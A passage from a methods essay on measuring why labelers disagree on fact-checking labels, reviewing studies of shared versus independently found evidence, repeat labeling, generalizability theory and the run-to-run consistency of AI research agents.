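Hau and colleagues found a limit to this agreement in a similar experiment with larger samples. Participants saw 50 draws from a deck of cards and chose between the deck and a sure payment after 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50 draws. Each had a "twin" who read the same results as percentages. The two groups made similar choices after five draws but had diverged by 50. For example, one deck paid 4 Swiss francs 80% of the time, while the sure payment was about 3 francs. After five draws, 57.5% of the samplers and 47.5% of their twins chose this deck, compared with 55% and 27.5% after 50.

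The reason may be that small samples make the choice too easy. Someone who draws five blanks and someone who reads that the chance of winning is 0% will both take the sure payment. The typical difference between the deck's average payout and the sure payment was 1.30 francs after five draws and 0.44 francs after 50. Hau and colleagues reanalyzed Rakow and colleagues' data and found that the samples there had also made the options look much further apart than they were.

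A swap design has the same weakness if most of its dossiers are one-sided. Almost everyone will answer alike after reading three pages that all refute a claim, so the study will show little difference in reasoning. The study should include items with mixed evidence, in roughly the proportion labelers will meet in practice, and report the components for these items separately.

Later work on gambles supports both findings. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Small, unrepresentative samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of it persisted when the researchers had practically eliminated this problem. People gave extra weight to recent outcomes if they could choose when to stop sampling. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022) tested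 several possible causes separately in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description*. Only unrepresentative samples had a significant effect, although a statistical model of the choices suggested that a smaller gap might exist even with equal information.

All these experiments compare the average choices of groups, not the spread of answers within them, and a list of payoffs is much simpler than a news article, so they don't measure V_E for researched labels. But they make it reasonable to assume that people use a dossier in much the same way as their own findings, though the effect of page order is less certain. A study can check this by returning a few collectors' own stripped dossiers to them after several weeks. If their disagreement stays at 440, the match between people and evidence is the more likely explanation. If it falls to 400, searching probably mattered, although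 the collectors may also remember their earlier answers.

### Own searches compared with shared links

*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) used something close to a swap design with real news. The analysis covers 368 articles, some flagged by Facebook's algorithms as worth checking and the rest popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated how misleading each article was, from 1 to 7. The researchers collected 54 ratings per article in each of three conditions, 18 each from liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each worker took part in only one condition.

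In the no-research condition, workers skimmed the article for about a minute and rated it. In the own-research condition, they also had up to five minutes to search for supporting and challenging evidence, and pasted a link to the most convincing page. In the shared-links condition, workers instead reviewed up to four links from the own-research workers: the most popular link among liberals, among moderates, among conservatives and overall. There were often fewer than four because several groups had the same favorite.

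Four journalists also rated the articles after doing their own research. The researchers compared each panel of raters, lay or professional, with a journalist who was not on that panel.

| | No research | Own research | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC | 0.422 | 0.458 | 0.510 |
| Within-article share of variance (1 − ICC) | 0.578 | 0.542 | 0.490 |
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings | 0.819 | 0.876 | 0.904 |
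| Correlation between one lay rater and one journalist | 0.463 | 0.521 | 0.524 |
| Lay raters needed to equal one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Lay raters needed to equal two journalists | More than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Lay raters needed to equal three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |

Workers agreed most when they had the same links. The within-article share of the variance fell by about a tenth, from 0.542 when they did their own research to 0.490 when they had the same links. This does not show that differences in evidence caused a tenth of the disagreement.

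This share is a ratio, and both of its parts may have changed, so the drop in the share may not match the drop in disagreement. Disagreement fell by a tenth only if the total variance of the ratings stayed the same. If the variance between articles stayed the same instead, disagreement fell by 19%. If the variance between articles was 23% higher with shared links, disagreement did not fall at all. The invented values show how pooling can change the total variance. Suppose the variance between items starts at 600 and disagreement starts at 400. If everyone reads one person's dossier, disagreement falls to 240. The other 160 becomes variance between items, because the dossier moves all the labels on an item together. The total stays at 1,000, so the within-item share falls from 0.40 to 0.24, the same 40% drop as in disagreement. If everyone reads the results of four pooled searches, and pooling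 averages their evidence effects, disagreement still falls to 240, but only 160 / 4 = 40 becomes variance between items. The share is then 240 / 880 = 0.27, a drop of 32%.

Resnick and colleagues pooled links from many searches and chose the most popular ones, so many of the own-research workers had probably already seen some of them. If so, sharing the links removed only the part of the evidence component that came from other pages. But the own-research workers chose their own evidence, so any match between their opinions and what they found would have added to their disagreement.

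Finally, different people took part in each condition. More people failed or abandoned the entry test when it included a search, so the own-research workers may have been more careful. Careful workers tend to have less residual noise, which would make the benefit of sharing links look smaller. These problems distort the result in different directions, so the figure of a tenth is neither an upper nor a lower limit for V_E. We can conclude only that sharing links left most of the disagreement in place in this study.

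### What remained of the political divide

Liberals and conservatives agreed more after doing their own research, and slightly more again with shared links. Their correlation could not have reached 1, because an average of 18 ratings still contains some noise. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how closely two random groups of k raters would agree:

r = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

With k = 18, this gives 0.93 without research, 0.94 with own research and 0.95 with shared links. The correlations between liberals and conservatives fell short of these values by 0.11, 0.06 and 0.05. Research therefore closed much of the gap between the two sides, and giving both sides the same links closed a little more. The small gap that remained presumably came from differences in how the two sides interpreted the articles and links, or in which links they opened.

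The averages combine topics that had different results. For the 109 political articles in the Facebook set, the correlations were 0.69, 0.81 and 0.79, so shared links brought liberals and conservatives no closer than their own searches did. For the non-political articles in that set, they were 0.90, 0.93 and 0.98. In the other set of articles, the correlations hardly changed, at 0.83, 0.83 and 0.85. Researchers who want to know whether politics affects labels through the evidence people find or through how they interpret it should therefore estimate the components separately for political items.

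### Why separate searches produced better averages

Workers agreed most when they had shared links, but their average ratings matched the journalists' better when they searched separately. The average of about 15 workers who searched separately predicted a journalist's ratings as well as the average of three other journalists did. With shared links, even the average of 54 workers did not predict them that well. The figure of 15 is uncertain (95% confidence interval 8 to 53), but when Resnick and colleagues resampled the articles, the average of all 54 workers who searched separately beat the average of three journalists in 97% of the samples, compared with 19% for workers with shared links.

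The likely explanation is correlated error. People who read the same unbalanced pages tend to be wrong in the same direction, and averaging can't remove an error they share. The table extends the earlier calculation for four labelers to other numbers of people, giving the variance of the average label around the item value. The last column again assumes that pooling four searches cuts V_E to 40 and leaves the other variances unchanged.

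| Labelers averaged | Each searches separately | All read one search | All read four pooled searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 280 |
| 4 | 100 | 220 | 100 |
| 15 | 27 | 176 | 56 |
| 54 | 7 | 164 | 44 |

Pooled evidence works better with a single labeler and makes no difference with four. With more than four, separate searches work better by a growing margin. The real results followed a similar pattern, but separate searches became better with fewer labelers. A single worker given shared links matched a journalist better than a single worker who did their own research in 71.5% of the resampled sets of articles. Separate searches did better in most of the sets with two workers, and in 98.4% with five.

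Other explanations are possible. The journalists had used the same form as the own-research workers and had also searched for themselves, so the two groups may have agreed partly because they found similar pages, which would make the workers look more accurate than they were. The own-research workers may also have been more careful, but greater care would have helped single workers too, and they did equally well under both conditions. Correlated error explains why the difference appeared only when the researchers averaged several ratings.

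Resnick and colleagues suspect that the best procedure would combine individual searches with links found by others, especially by people with different political views. A study that uses dossiers can also avoid correlated error by giving each labeler a different one, so that the average draws on as many searches as there are labelers. Several people need to read the same dossier only if the study aims to measure the components of disagreement or find out why labelers disagree.

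### Checking whether the recorded evidence supports the verdict

Some projects give one person's evidence to another as a quality check. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) describes a dataset of 4,568 real claims that professional organizations had fact-checked. For each claim, one annotator read the professional article, wrote questions, answered them from web sources other than the article, and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. Another annotator, who saw only the claim and the questions and answers, then chose a verdict and wrote a justification. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps. If the new verdicts also differed, the researchers discarded the claim.

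In each part of the finished dataset, between 24% and 28% of the claims had needed this repeat. These mismatches do not measure differences in reasoning alone. The annotator who collected the evidence had read a professional's conclusion and may have relied on facts missing from the answers. The other annotator may have had too little evidence, or may have interpreted the same evidence differently.

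The check helps build a dataset because it removes verdicts that the recorded evidence doesn't support. But it would spoil a study of disagreement, because it also discards the items on which careful people reason differently. Researchers who run a swap design should keep every item and mark those with conflicting labels.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also had new annotators research 100 of the claims again. The two sets of verdicts had an agreement score of 0.619, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. With four possible verdicts, the score assumes that two people would agree on a quarter of claims by chance, so 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.619 = 71% of the verdicts were the same. But the recorded evidence looked very different, with a similarity of only 0.22 between the two sets of questions and answers, and 0.28 between the questions alone.

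Those low scores exaggerate the difference because the measure compares wording. For a claim about alcohol consumption in South Africa, one annotator noted that the country ranked ninth of 53 in Africa, while another gave the average consumption per person. The researchers found that low scores often came from annotators asking equivalent questions in different words, or using different sources that led to the same verdict. The evidence component, V_E, can therefore be small even when labelers use different evidence, because it depends on how much the sources change the labels.

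Separate researchers disagreed on 29% of claims, close to the roughly one-quarter that failed the check on recorded evidence, but searching separately may add more disagreement than this small gap suggests. The 100 claims came from the finished dataset, which excluded those that had failed the check twice, and the professional article gave both sets of annotators a common starting point. A random sample of claims, without the article, could produce a much larger gap.

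### Shared evidence in summarized form

Long dossiers take time to read, so researchers may want an AI model to summarize them. *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (Roitero, Wright and colleagues, 2025) shows how summaries can affect agreement. The experiment used 120 political statements, with verdicts from PolitiFact and at least ten web pages for each. Every worker saw the titles and short extracts of the pages. Clicking on a link opened the full page for 100 workers and a summary by the language model Llama 3 for another 100. Five workers in each group judged each statement on a six-point scale.

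Workers with summaries agreed with each other more than workers with full pages did, both overall and for every category of statement except the most blatant falsehoods. But their individual answers were no more accurate, with 31% matching PolitiFact's verdict in both groups. When the researchers took the most common answer from each set of five workers, 42% matched with full pages and 38% with summaries. That difference may be chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if workers with summaries tended to make the same mistakes.

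Summarizing evidence requires deciding which facts matter, which is part of the labeler's work. If a summary omits a margin of error, Ruth and Tomas can't disagree about how to interpret it, and they may agree on a worse answer. In a swap design, this would make the reasoning component look too small. The prompt in this experiment also included an instruction to keep responses "positive in nature", which could soften a critical source. Roitero and colleagues warn that summaries may omit nuances that matter in complex cases.

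According to the click records, about 85% of workers in each group opened only one link per statement, and about as many did not go past the first link in the list. They had the same list of pages, but most of what they read in detail came from the top page. Researchers who want people to read a whole dossier should keep it short, require them to open every page, and check the log to confirm that they did. Shuffling the pages separately for each reader prevents the same page from always coming first, but if people read only the first page, two readers of the same dossier will read different evidence.

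### What a dossier leaves out

A dossier contains the pages someone found, but not the searches that found nothing. Suppose Marek runs six searches for an independent report supporting the town's figures and finds none. He may conclude that no such report exists and lower his estimate. Another labeler who receives only the university evaluation can't tell whether Marek looked for other reports or stopped after one page. Labelers may guess differently about this, and their disagreement adds to the reasoning component even though the missing information was part of Marek's evidence.

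The researchers can restore some of this by adding a neutral search note to each dossier. Ines's might read, "Two queries, under four minutes, two of the first ten results opened." A reader who knows this will probably give less weight to the agreement between her two sources. Marek's note could list what he looked for and didn't find. The AVeriTeC format already allows such entries, and annotators marked about 4% of their questions as unanswerable because they could find no evidence. A study can measure the note's effect by giving it to a random half of the readers and comparing their labels with those of the other half.

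Labelers reading a dossier also can't ask an expert new questions. The traffic engineer might have told Petra only that injuries fell by a third. A labeler reading the transcript may want to know whether fewer people cycled after 2016, but can't ask. Knowing what to ask next is part of good judgment, and labelers can't use that skill with a fixed dossier.

Studies that give doctors identical information about a patient have the same limitation. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose two of nine written cases each. Two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis only about 55% of the time. Since they had identical evidence, V_E can't explain their disagreement. But in a clinic they could have asked the patient about an unclear symptom. The patient's answers might have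 settled the diagnosis for both doctors, or the doctors might have asked different questions and disagreed more.

A swap design can test this by collecting two labels from each reader. The reader first labels the item from the fixed transcript, then sends the expert one follow-up question, reads the answer and labels the item again. If readers often change their labels, the fixed dossiers left out something important. The same procedure works with an AI assistant if the saved conversation can still be continued with the same version of the model. Only the first labels should go into the four comparisons, because readers who ask different questions no longer have the same evidence.

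## Repeating the research from scratch on the same item

A swap design shows how people judge evidence that someone else collected. Researchers can measure how much a whole research session varies, including the search, by asking people to research the same item again from scratch. What they learn depends on who repeats the research.

If new labelers research the Harlow Bay claim from scratch, their disagreement with the original labelers averages 400, the full amount. Repeating the research shows whether the average label is reproducible, but not why individual labels differ.

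If Ines researches the claim again after a delay, her general leaning affects both labels equally and cancels out, as it does when one person judges two different dossiers. The disagreement between her two labels therefore averages 280, which corresponds to a typical gap of 24 points. For example, she might answer 74 in May and 50 in July. The other 120 of the 400 is V_R, the part that comes from stable differences between people.

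Repeating an item with a new search gives a different result from repeating it with a fresh dossier only if people have lasting search habits. Suppose Ines always starts with official websites, so her second search resembles her first. If the estimated evidence component is 240 when people repeat their own searches and 280 when they get fresh dossiers, the difference of 40 comes from such habits. Without the dossiers, the researchers would have counted that 40 as reasoning.

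### Estimating several variances at once

Classical test theory treats a score as a true value plus a single error. Generalizability theory divides that error by source. A generalizability study, or G study, estimates the variance from each source. A decision study, or D study, uses those estimates to predict how precise other designs would be.

*An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (US National Council on Measurement in Education, 2025) illustrates both steps with a writing test in which two raters score each person's answers to four prompts. The estimated components imply an error variance of 0.12 for an average over three prompts and two raters. Doubling the number of prompts would cut this to 0.075, while doubling the number of raters would cut it only to 0.095, because a person's score depends more on the prompt than on the rater.

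For researched labels, the fullest layout has every labeler research every item in at least two sessions. This is a crossed layout, and its model is:

label = overall mean + item + labeler + labeler-by-item + session

The table splits the 120 in V_R into two invented parts.

| Effect | What it contains | Invented variance |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Differences between item values | 600 |
| Labeler | A labeler's general severity | 30 |
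| Labeler-by-item | A labeler's leaning on one item | 90 |
| Session | Evidence, interaction and residual noise | 280 |

Few studies can ask every labeler to research every item. In a nested layout, each item has its own labelers, and the 30 and the 90 merge into V_R, which is 120. If each labeler has two sessions, half the squared difference between a labeler's two labels, averaged over all labelers and items, estimates the 280. To estimate V_R, researchers average each labeler's two labels, calculate the variance of these averages among the labelers on an item, and double it. The expected result is 280 + 2 × 120 = 520. Subtracting 280 and halving the remainder gives 120.

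If every labeler researches an item only once, no calculation can separate the 120 from the 280. NCME calls this "the problem of one", where a design with only one condition for some source of error mixes that source with another.

Real data usually have gaps, with some labelers missing a second session. The function lmer, in the statistical language R, can still fit the crossed model:

label ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | labeler) + (1 | item:labeler)

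The leftover variance is the session variance. If the sessions use dossiers and some labelers reread the same dossier, we can split this variance by adding a term for the dossier and a term for each combination of labeler and dossier. The dossier term accounts for 160, the combination term for 40, and the remaining 80 is left over.

lmer never returns a negative variance, so it can hide a warning such as the interaction of −10 that memory produced in the swap design. That makes the subtraction worth doing by hand as well. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) estimates 31 variance components by subtraction. It keeps negative estimates while calculating the other components and sets them to zero only in the reported results.

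### When people remember the first session

The figure of 280 assumes that the second session is truly fresh. Suppose Ines goes back to half of her earlier sources. Only the other half of her evidence changes, so the evidence component and the interaction, which total 200, count half as much:

(0.5 × 200) + 80 = 180

The stable part then appears to be 400 − 180 = 220 instead of 120. Anyone who ignored the revisits would attribute 55% of the disagreement to lasting differences between people, when the true share is 30%.

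The logs show which pages Ines reopened, so the researchers can correct for the overlap. If they know from reread dossiers that residual noise is 80, they can subtract it and divide the remaining 100 by the fraction of new sources, 0.5, to recover the 200. They can also compare pairs of sessions with the same overlap, since different people also find some of the same pages. If every pair shares a fifth of its sources, the disagreement is 368 between different people and 240 between two sessions by one person. The gap of 128 is close to the correct 120.

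Researchers can't learn everything a person remembers from logs. Ines may recall what the newspaper reported without reopening it, or remember only that she answered 74. Before the second session, the researchers should ask whether she recognizes the claim and what she remembers about it.

A long enough delay reduces the problem. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Fifteen of these did not make the interval between labelings clear, and most of the others repeated the items within a single session. Two papers compared several intervals, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In both, people became less consistent as the interval grew.

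In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), 22 people judged 96 texts for hate speech twice, two to eight weeks apart. They gave the same answer 74.5% of the time. Agreement showed no sign of declining further after two weeks, although the data were limited, so two weeks is a reasonable minimum for short texts. People will probably remember an hour of research for longer than a short text, so waiting a month or two seems safer for researched labels.

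Researchers can also disguise the repeated items. In the second round of the hate speech study, half of the texts appeared in a different language that the annotators also knew. Changing the language did not make people less consistent (76.9% agreement, compared with 72.3% for texts in the same language). In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of AI responses and saw some pairs again much later with the two responses in reverse order. A labeling study could reword the Harlow Bay claim and place it among new items, but a careless rewording may change what the claim means. Labelers may also recognize the claim as soon as they see familiar search results. A clean browser profile at least removes old search suggestions and the color that marks visited links.

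Some material naturally contains repeated passages. For *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one person analyzed the grammar of medieval Latin documents in which the same formulas recurred weeks or months later. Working without a record of the earlier decisions, the annotator made the same ones more than 99% of the time. The paper treats that figure as an upper bound, because formulaic passages are the easiest to analyze consistently.

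Waiting longer also gives the web and the labelers more time to change. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), agreement between annotators fell as the time between their labels grew. The later batches coincided with university deadlines, so fatigue or haste may explain the drop. Whatever the cause, a fair comparison of same-labeler pairs with different-labeler pairs uses the same dates for both. For example, Ines's labels from May and July should be compared with Ines's label from May and Marek's from July.

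### How consistent people are with themselves

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues also had 16 crowd workers label the same 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart, across four tasks. Workers disagreed with their own earlier labels 25.8% of the time and with each other 33.3% of the time. By this measure, about three-quarters of the disagreement between people would have occurred even if everyone had held the same opinions.

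These tasks required no research, so the evidence component was zero. In the worked example, residual noise makes up a third of the disagreement between people with the same evidence (80 of 240). In real data, noise can be a much larger share, at least for texts like these, which the researchers chose because earlier annotators disagreed about them.

Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped to use the two agreement figures to identify the cause of a disagreement. If people are consistent with themselves but not with each other, they may hold different, equally valid views. If they are inconsistent in both ways, the item may be ambiguous or the work careless. To test this, two experts classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications had no significant relationship with the agreement figures, and the experts often disagreed with each other. Self-consistency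 helps estimate how much noise there is, but it doesn't reliably show why an item produces it.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured agreement on techniques of social influence in texts before and after a long annotation project. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, annotators scored 0.442 with themselves and about 0.32 with each other. Those with relevant expertise had higher self-agreement than the others (0.514 compared with 0.394), which suggests that training helps. Some inconsistency may come from learning, since perfect self-agreement would, according to the paper, rule out any improvement in competence.

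Something similar may have happened in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), where two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, which was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own earlier scores. If the annotators had come to understand the task in the same way, comparing each person's old and new scores would treat that shared change as noise. But their scores changed most on the texts where they had originally disagreed most, and large disagreements also tend to shrink by chance when texts are scored again.

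Researchers can check for a shared change in labelers' standards by including some new labelers in the second round. If the returning labelers' labels have shifted in one direction and the new labelers' labels match the first round, the returning labelers have probably changed their standards.

### Six sessions per item

Suppose a study can pay for six research sessions per item. If L labelers each complete S sessions, the error variance of the item's average label is:

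V_R / L + (V_E + V_ER + V_N) / (L × S)

Repeating a session averages out changes in evidence and noise, but only new people average out stable differences between people.

| Who does the six sessions | From V_R | From the other components | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six labelers, once each | 20.0 | 46.7 | 66.7 |
| Five labelers, one of them twice | 26.7 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| Three labelers, twice each | 40.0 | 46.7 | 86.7 |
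| Two labelers, three times each | 60.0 | 46.7 | 106.7 |
| One labeler, six times | 120.0 | 46.7 | 166.7 |

Six different labelers give the most precise average. If three labelers each repeat the research and revisit half of their sources, the error variance is 220 / 3 + 180 / 6 = 103.3, which is even higher than in the table. Repeats by one person are worth collecting to estimate the variance components rather than to improve the average.

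A study doesn't need many repeat sessions. With about 300 independent pairs of sessions in which the same person does both, and 300 pairs by different people, it could estimate V_R with a standard error of 40. In a study of 500 items, the researchers could, for each of 300 items, ask one labeler to repeat the research. The error variance for those items would rise only from 66.7 to 73.3, and the other 200 would keep six different labelers.

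The best allocation depends on variances that nobody knows in advance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in the real study, followed by a D study. This advice is about AI systems but also applies to people. For example, a pilot with five graduate students would provide little information about V_R among crowd workers.

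### Four monthly runs of the same fact-checking task

In May 2020, Roitero and colleagues had ten crowd workers research and judge each of 60 statements about COVID-19, ten from each of PolitiFact's six truth ratings. They repeated the task with new workers in June, July and August. The results of identical queries changed between the four batches.

| Pair of runs | Correlation between individual judgments |
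|---|---|
| May and June | 0.33 |
| May and July | 0.20 |
| May and August | 0.10 |
| June and July | 0.21 |
| June and August | 0.10 |
| July and August | 0.08 |

The averages of ten judgments were much more stable, correlating at 0.87 between May and June. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.83 from the individual correlation of 0.33. Averages can therefore be reproducible even when individual labels are very noisy, although the formula predicts only 0.47 for July and August.

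Carelessness seems to explain much of the decline. Roitero and colleagues read the workers' justifications for 24 statements that workers had often misjudged. They counted an answer as noise if the linked page had nothing to do with the statement and the written reason explained nothing. One worker, for example, linked to a Wikipedia page defining "truthfulness". Such answers rose from 27 in May to 42, 102 and 166 in the following months, or from about 15% to 75% of the answers they classified. The rate was probably lower for the other 36 statements. Average time per statement also fell, from 222 seconds in May to 140 in August.

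Changes to the web over those months are a less convincing explanation. Some workers from earlier runs returned for later ones, and their average error stayed about the same. In August, they spent 213 seconds per statement, far more than the new workers. Returning workers may be unusually conscientious, but they were searching the same changed web as the new workers.

The experiment can't show how much one person's judgment of the same statement varies, because Amazon Mechanical Turk assigned the tasks and these returning workers usually received a different set of statements. To measure that variation, a study has to control which items each returning labeler gets.

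The researchers identified careless answers from the recorded links and reasons. With only the labels, they would have seen agreement fall and could have mistaken this for growing differences in evidence or opinion.

### How much AI agents' conclusions vary between runs

An AI research agent normally keeps no memory of earlier runs, so each repeat starts from scratch. Researchers can also give it exactly the same evidence each time to isolate its residual noise, which is the variation in its answers that remains when the evidence is fixed.

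*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents analyze each simulated financial dataset from scratch three times, reaching a yes-or-no conclusion each time. Two runs on the same data disagreed 12% of the time for the model Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. This variation accounted for 26%, 41% and 46% of the variance of a single decision. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, was much less consistent. Its three runs all agreed on only 15% of the datasets that contained a weak effect.

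Letting agents find their own evidence can add further variation. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems organize research papers compared with experts. Twelve models repeated the test three times. When they worked from fixed material, the standard deviation of one main score was at most 0.43 percentage points. Scores varied more when agents retrieved papers themselves. These scores are averages over the whole test, so larger changes on individual items may have canceled out.

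Zhai and colleagues tried to trace the variation in agents' answers to particular parts of the process by letting one part make random choices while the others always chose the most likely output. On average across their settings, two runs gave different answers 41% of the time when only the choice of queries was random, 45% when only the summaries of pages were random, and 49% when only the reasoning was random. Randomness in the first step led to different answers 53% of the time, compared with 34% for randomness in the third step.

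The 41% and the 49% do not measure separate evidence and reasoning components, because an agent that draws a different conclusion from its first page will search for something different next. In this experiment, random reasoning changed the citations more than random queries did. Pykälä and Kaski had no way to hold the pages constant in the commercial service they used, so they likewise could not tell whether their ten reports differed because the agent had found different pages or had summarized the same pages differently.

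A single run can also make luck look like ability. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, first ran nine agents once on each of 80 tasks. Two of them, DeepSeek and Gemini, then repeated every task twice. The repeat runs succeeded in 70% of cases where the first run had succeeded and in 6% of cases where it had failed. The variance between repeated runs was 0.054, equal to 63% of the variance that the original analysis had attributed to particular agents doing better or worse on particular tasks. Much of what looked like an agent's special strength or weakness may therefore have been chance.

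### When agents can stand in for human repeats

If agents will supply a study's labels, repeated runs are the right way to measure their consistency. The runs need the same model, settings and search tool as the real study, because all of these affect the result. Zhai and colleagues cut the rate of different answers from 62% to 38% by requiring structured output and keeping only queries that several drafts had in common. Accuracy also rose, from 24% to 36%.

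Researchers can also rehearse a study with agents before running it with human labelers. A few hundred runs can show whether the log misses pages, whether the software detects reprints, and whether the analysis can recover a difference that the researchers built in.

Agents might also help choose which items people should research twice. If agents' runs on an item open different pages and reach different conclusions, people's labels may also vary more on that item. The researchers should test this on a small sample before relying on it, and the sample must include some items on which the agents agreed.

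Agents can't supply the human values of V_R, V_ER or V_N. Ten runs of one model resemble one labeler researching an item ten times. Even if the model had the same variances as a person, the error variance of its ten-run average would be 120 + 280 / 10 = 148, higher than the 133 for three people with one session each. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a procedure for auditing the brands that language models recommend, uses generalizability theory to decide whether an audit needs more repeats or more models. Adding models averages out the biases of individual models, but a group of models is not a sample of the people whose disagreement the study is meant to explain.

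Agents' answers may not vary between repeats the way people's do, either. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared an expert with three AI models on dividing Sumerian myths into segments and naming each segment's function. The expert did this three times per myth, from five weeks to ten months apart, while the models repeated it almost immediately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, agreement between repeats on the function names was 0.17 to 0.29 for the expert and 0.50 to 0.85 for the models.

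Shvets treats the expert's consistency and the models' consistency as two kinds of reliability, since only the expert had months in which to change. But the expert and the models also varied in different ways when they repeated the task. In all three myths, the expert divided the text in much the same places but often changed the names of the parts. The models showed no such consistent pattern, and on one myth two of them were more consistent in naming the parts than in dividing the text. This is only one expert, who also invented the naming scheme, so other people may vary in other ways. Still, a study that used the models to estimate this expert's noise would have underestimated it, and sometimes located it in the wrong part of the task.

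## How large the evidence and reasoning parts have been where someone measured them

No published labeling study seems to have combined full logs of what people read, dossiers swapped between labelers, and repeated sessions by the same person, so nobody has measured all four components of disagreement for researched labels. Several studies have used parts of this design. Aslett and colleagues logged searches but didn't swap the results between people. Resnick and colleagues compared separate searches with shared links but didn't have anyone repeat a session. In *FEVER* (2018), a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, annotators marked the sentences that supported or refuted each claim. They all started from the same introductory passages and could add other Wikipedia pages, so their evidence probably differed less than it would after an open search.

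These partial studies can still show how much people disagree when they have the same evidence. We have to look at other kinds of judgment, such as house price forecasts, and accept some strong assumptions to find out how much disagreement comes from evidence and how much from reasoning.

### Disagreement over the same evidence

Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, asked crowd workers whether sections of Wikipedia articles supported a claim, refuted it or were neutral. The claims in the dataset, later known as AmbiFC, come from real search queries, such as whether sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild. Each section had fewer than 20 sentences, and the instructions ruled out other sources and personal knowledge. Two people judged every section, and three more judged it if the first two had found any evidence there.

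All workers gave the same answer on 63,201 sections. They disagreed between "supported" and "neutral" on 20,366 sections, between "refuted" and "neutral" on 10,778, and between "supported" and "refuted" on 6,248. Because a section that received all three answers may appear in all three counts, the share with full agreement could be anywhere from 63% to 72%. That range overstates agreement, because a section that the first two workers called neutral never got a third opinion. The agreement score, which corrects for chance, was only 0.361.

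In at least three-quarters of the disputed sections, the workers disagreed about whether the passage was evidence at all, rather than about whether it supported or refuted the claim. For instance, the article on Italian sausage explains that the sweet kind has added basil. One reader might think this refutes the claim, while another might think it isn't enough to decide.

Carelessness explains only some of the disagreement. The researchers reviewed more than 12,000 tasks and found that workers had failed to follow the guidelines in 3.2% of them, even though the review focused on workers who made more errors. But a reviewer can't tell whether a worker who gave a reasonable answer would have changed it a week later, so the disagreement includes an unknown amount of residual noise as well as differences in reasoning.

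For 15% of the claims in AmbiFC, one section supported the claim and another section of the same article refuted it. For example, "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in the United Kingdom but false in the United States. Two labelers who each stopped at the first relevant section they found could give opposite answers to this claim while reasoning in the same way.

Agreement was much higher in *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), where three annotators judged the same 50 claims using the same search results. A language model, instructed to pick only checkable statements, had extracted the claims from AI-written answers. For each claim, the annotators saw up to ten Google results with titles, short extracts and links. All three agreed on 41 claims, two agreed on seven, and each gave a different answer on the other two. On average, two annotators therefore disagreed about 13% of the time,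 and the agreement score was 0.73. With so few claims, the true rate of full agreement could be between about 69% and 90%.

Song and colleagues examined the nine disputed claims and found four causes:

- An annotator made a mistake, such as misreading a name.
- Annotators interpreted the wording differently, for example when a claim used "can" and the source used "could".
- The claim was long and complex.
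- The evidence supported the claim only indirectly, and someone missed the connection.

Labelers might catch a misread name or a missed connection on a second reading, so these causes are mostly residual noise. Different interpretations of "can" and "could" are more likely to persist, but an instruction could resolve them. Nine disagreements are too few to show how common each cause is.

Song and colleagues also checked whether more evidence would have helped with 15 claims that the annotators had found inconclusive. Reading the full web pages behind the search results settled one claim, and two others were too vague to check. They searched again for the remaining 12 and found only a weak contradiction of one. Longer searches would have changed few verdicts on claims like these.

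The evidence component was close to zero in both projects, so it can't explain why one agreement score was twice the other. The projects used different claims and different labelers. AmbiFC's claims came from search queries, which are often ambiguous, whereas the *VERISCORE* claims were meant to be specific. Agreement in AmbiFC also varied by passage. The score was 0.522 for article introductions and lower for later sections, where relevant information was harder to find.

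### Research teams with the same data

Experiments in which many research teams analyze one dataset suggest that experts often disagree even when they have more time than the crowd workers in AmbiFC, who spent a median of 23 seconds per paragraph.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same soccer records and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. There is a 44% chance that two of these teams picked at random would differ on whether the effect was significant.

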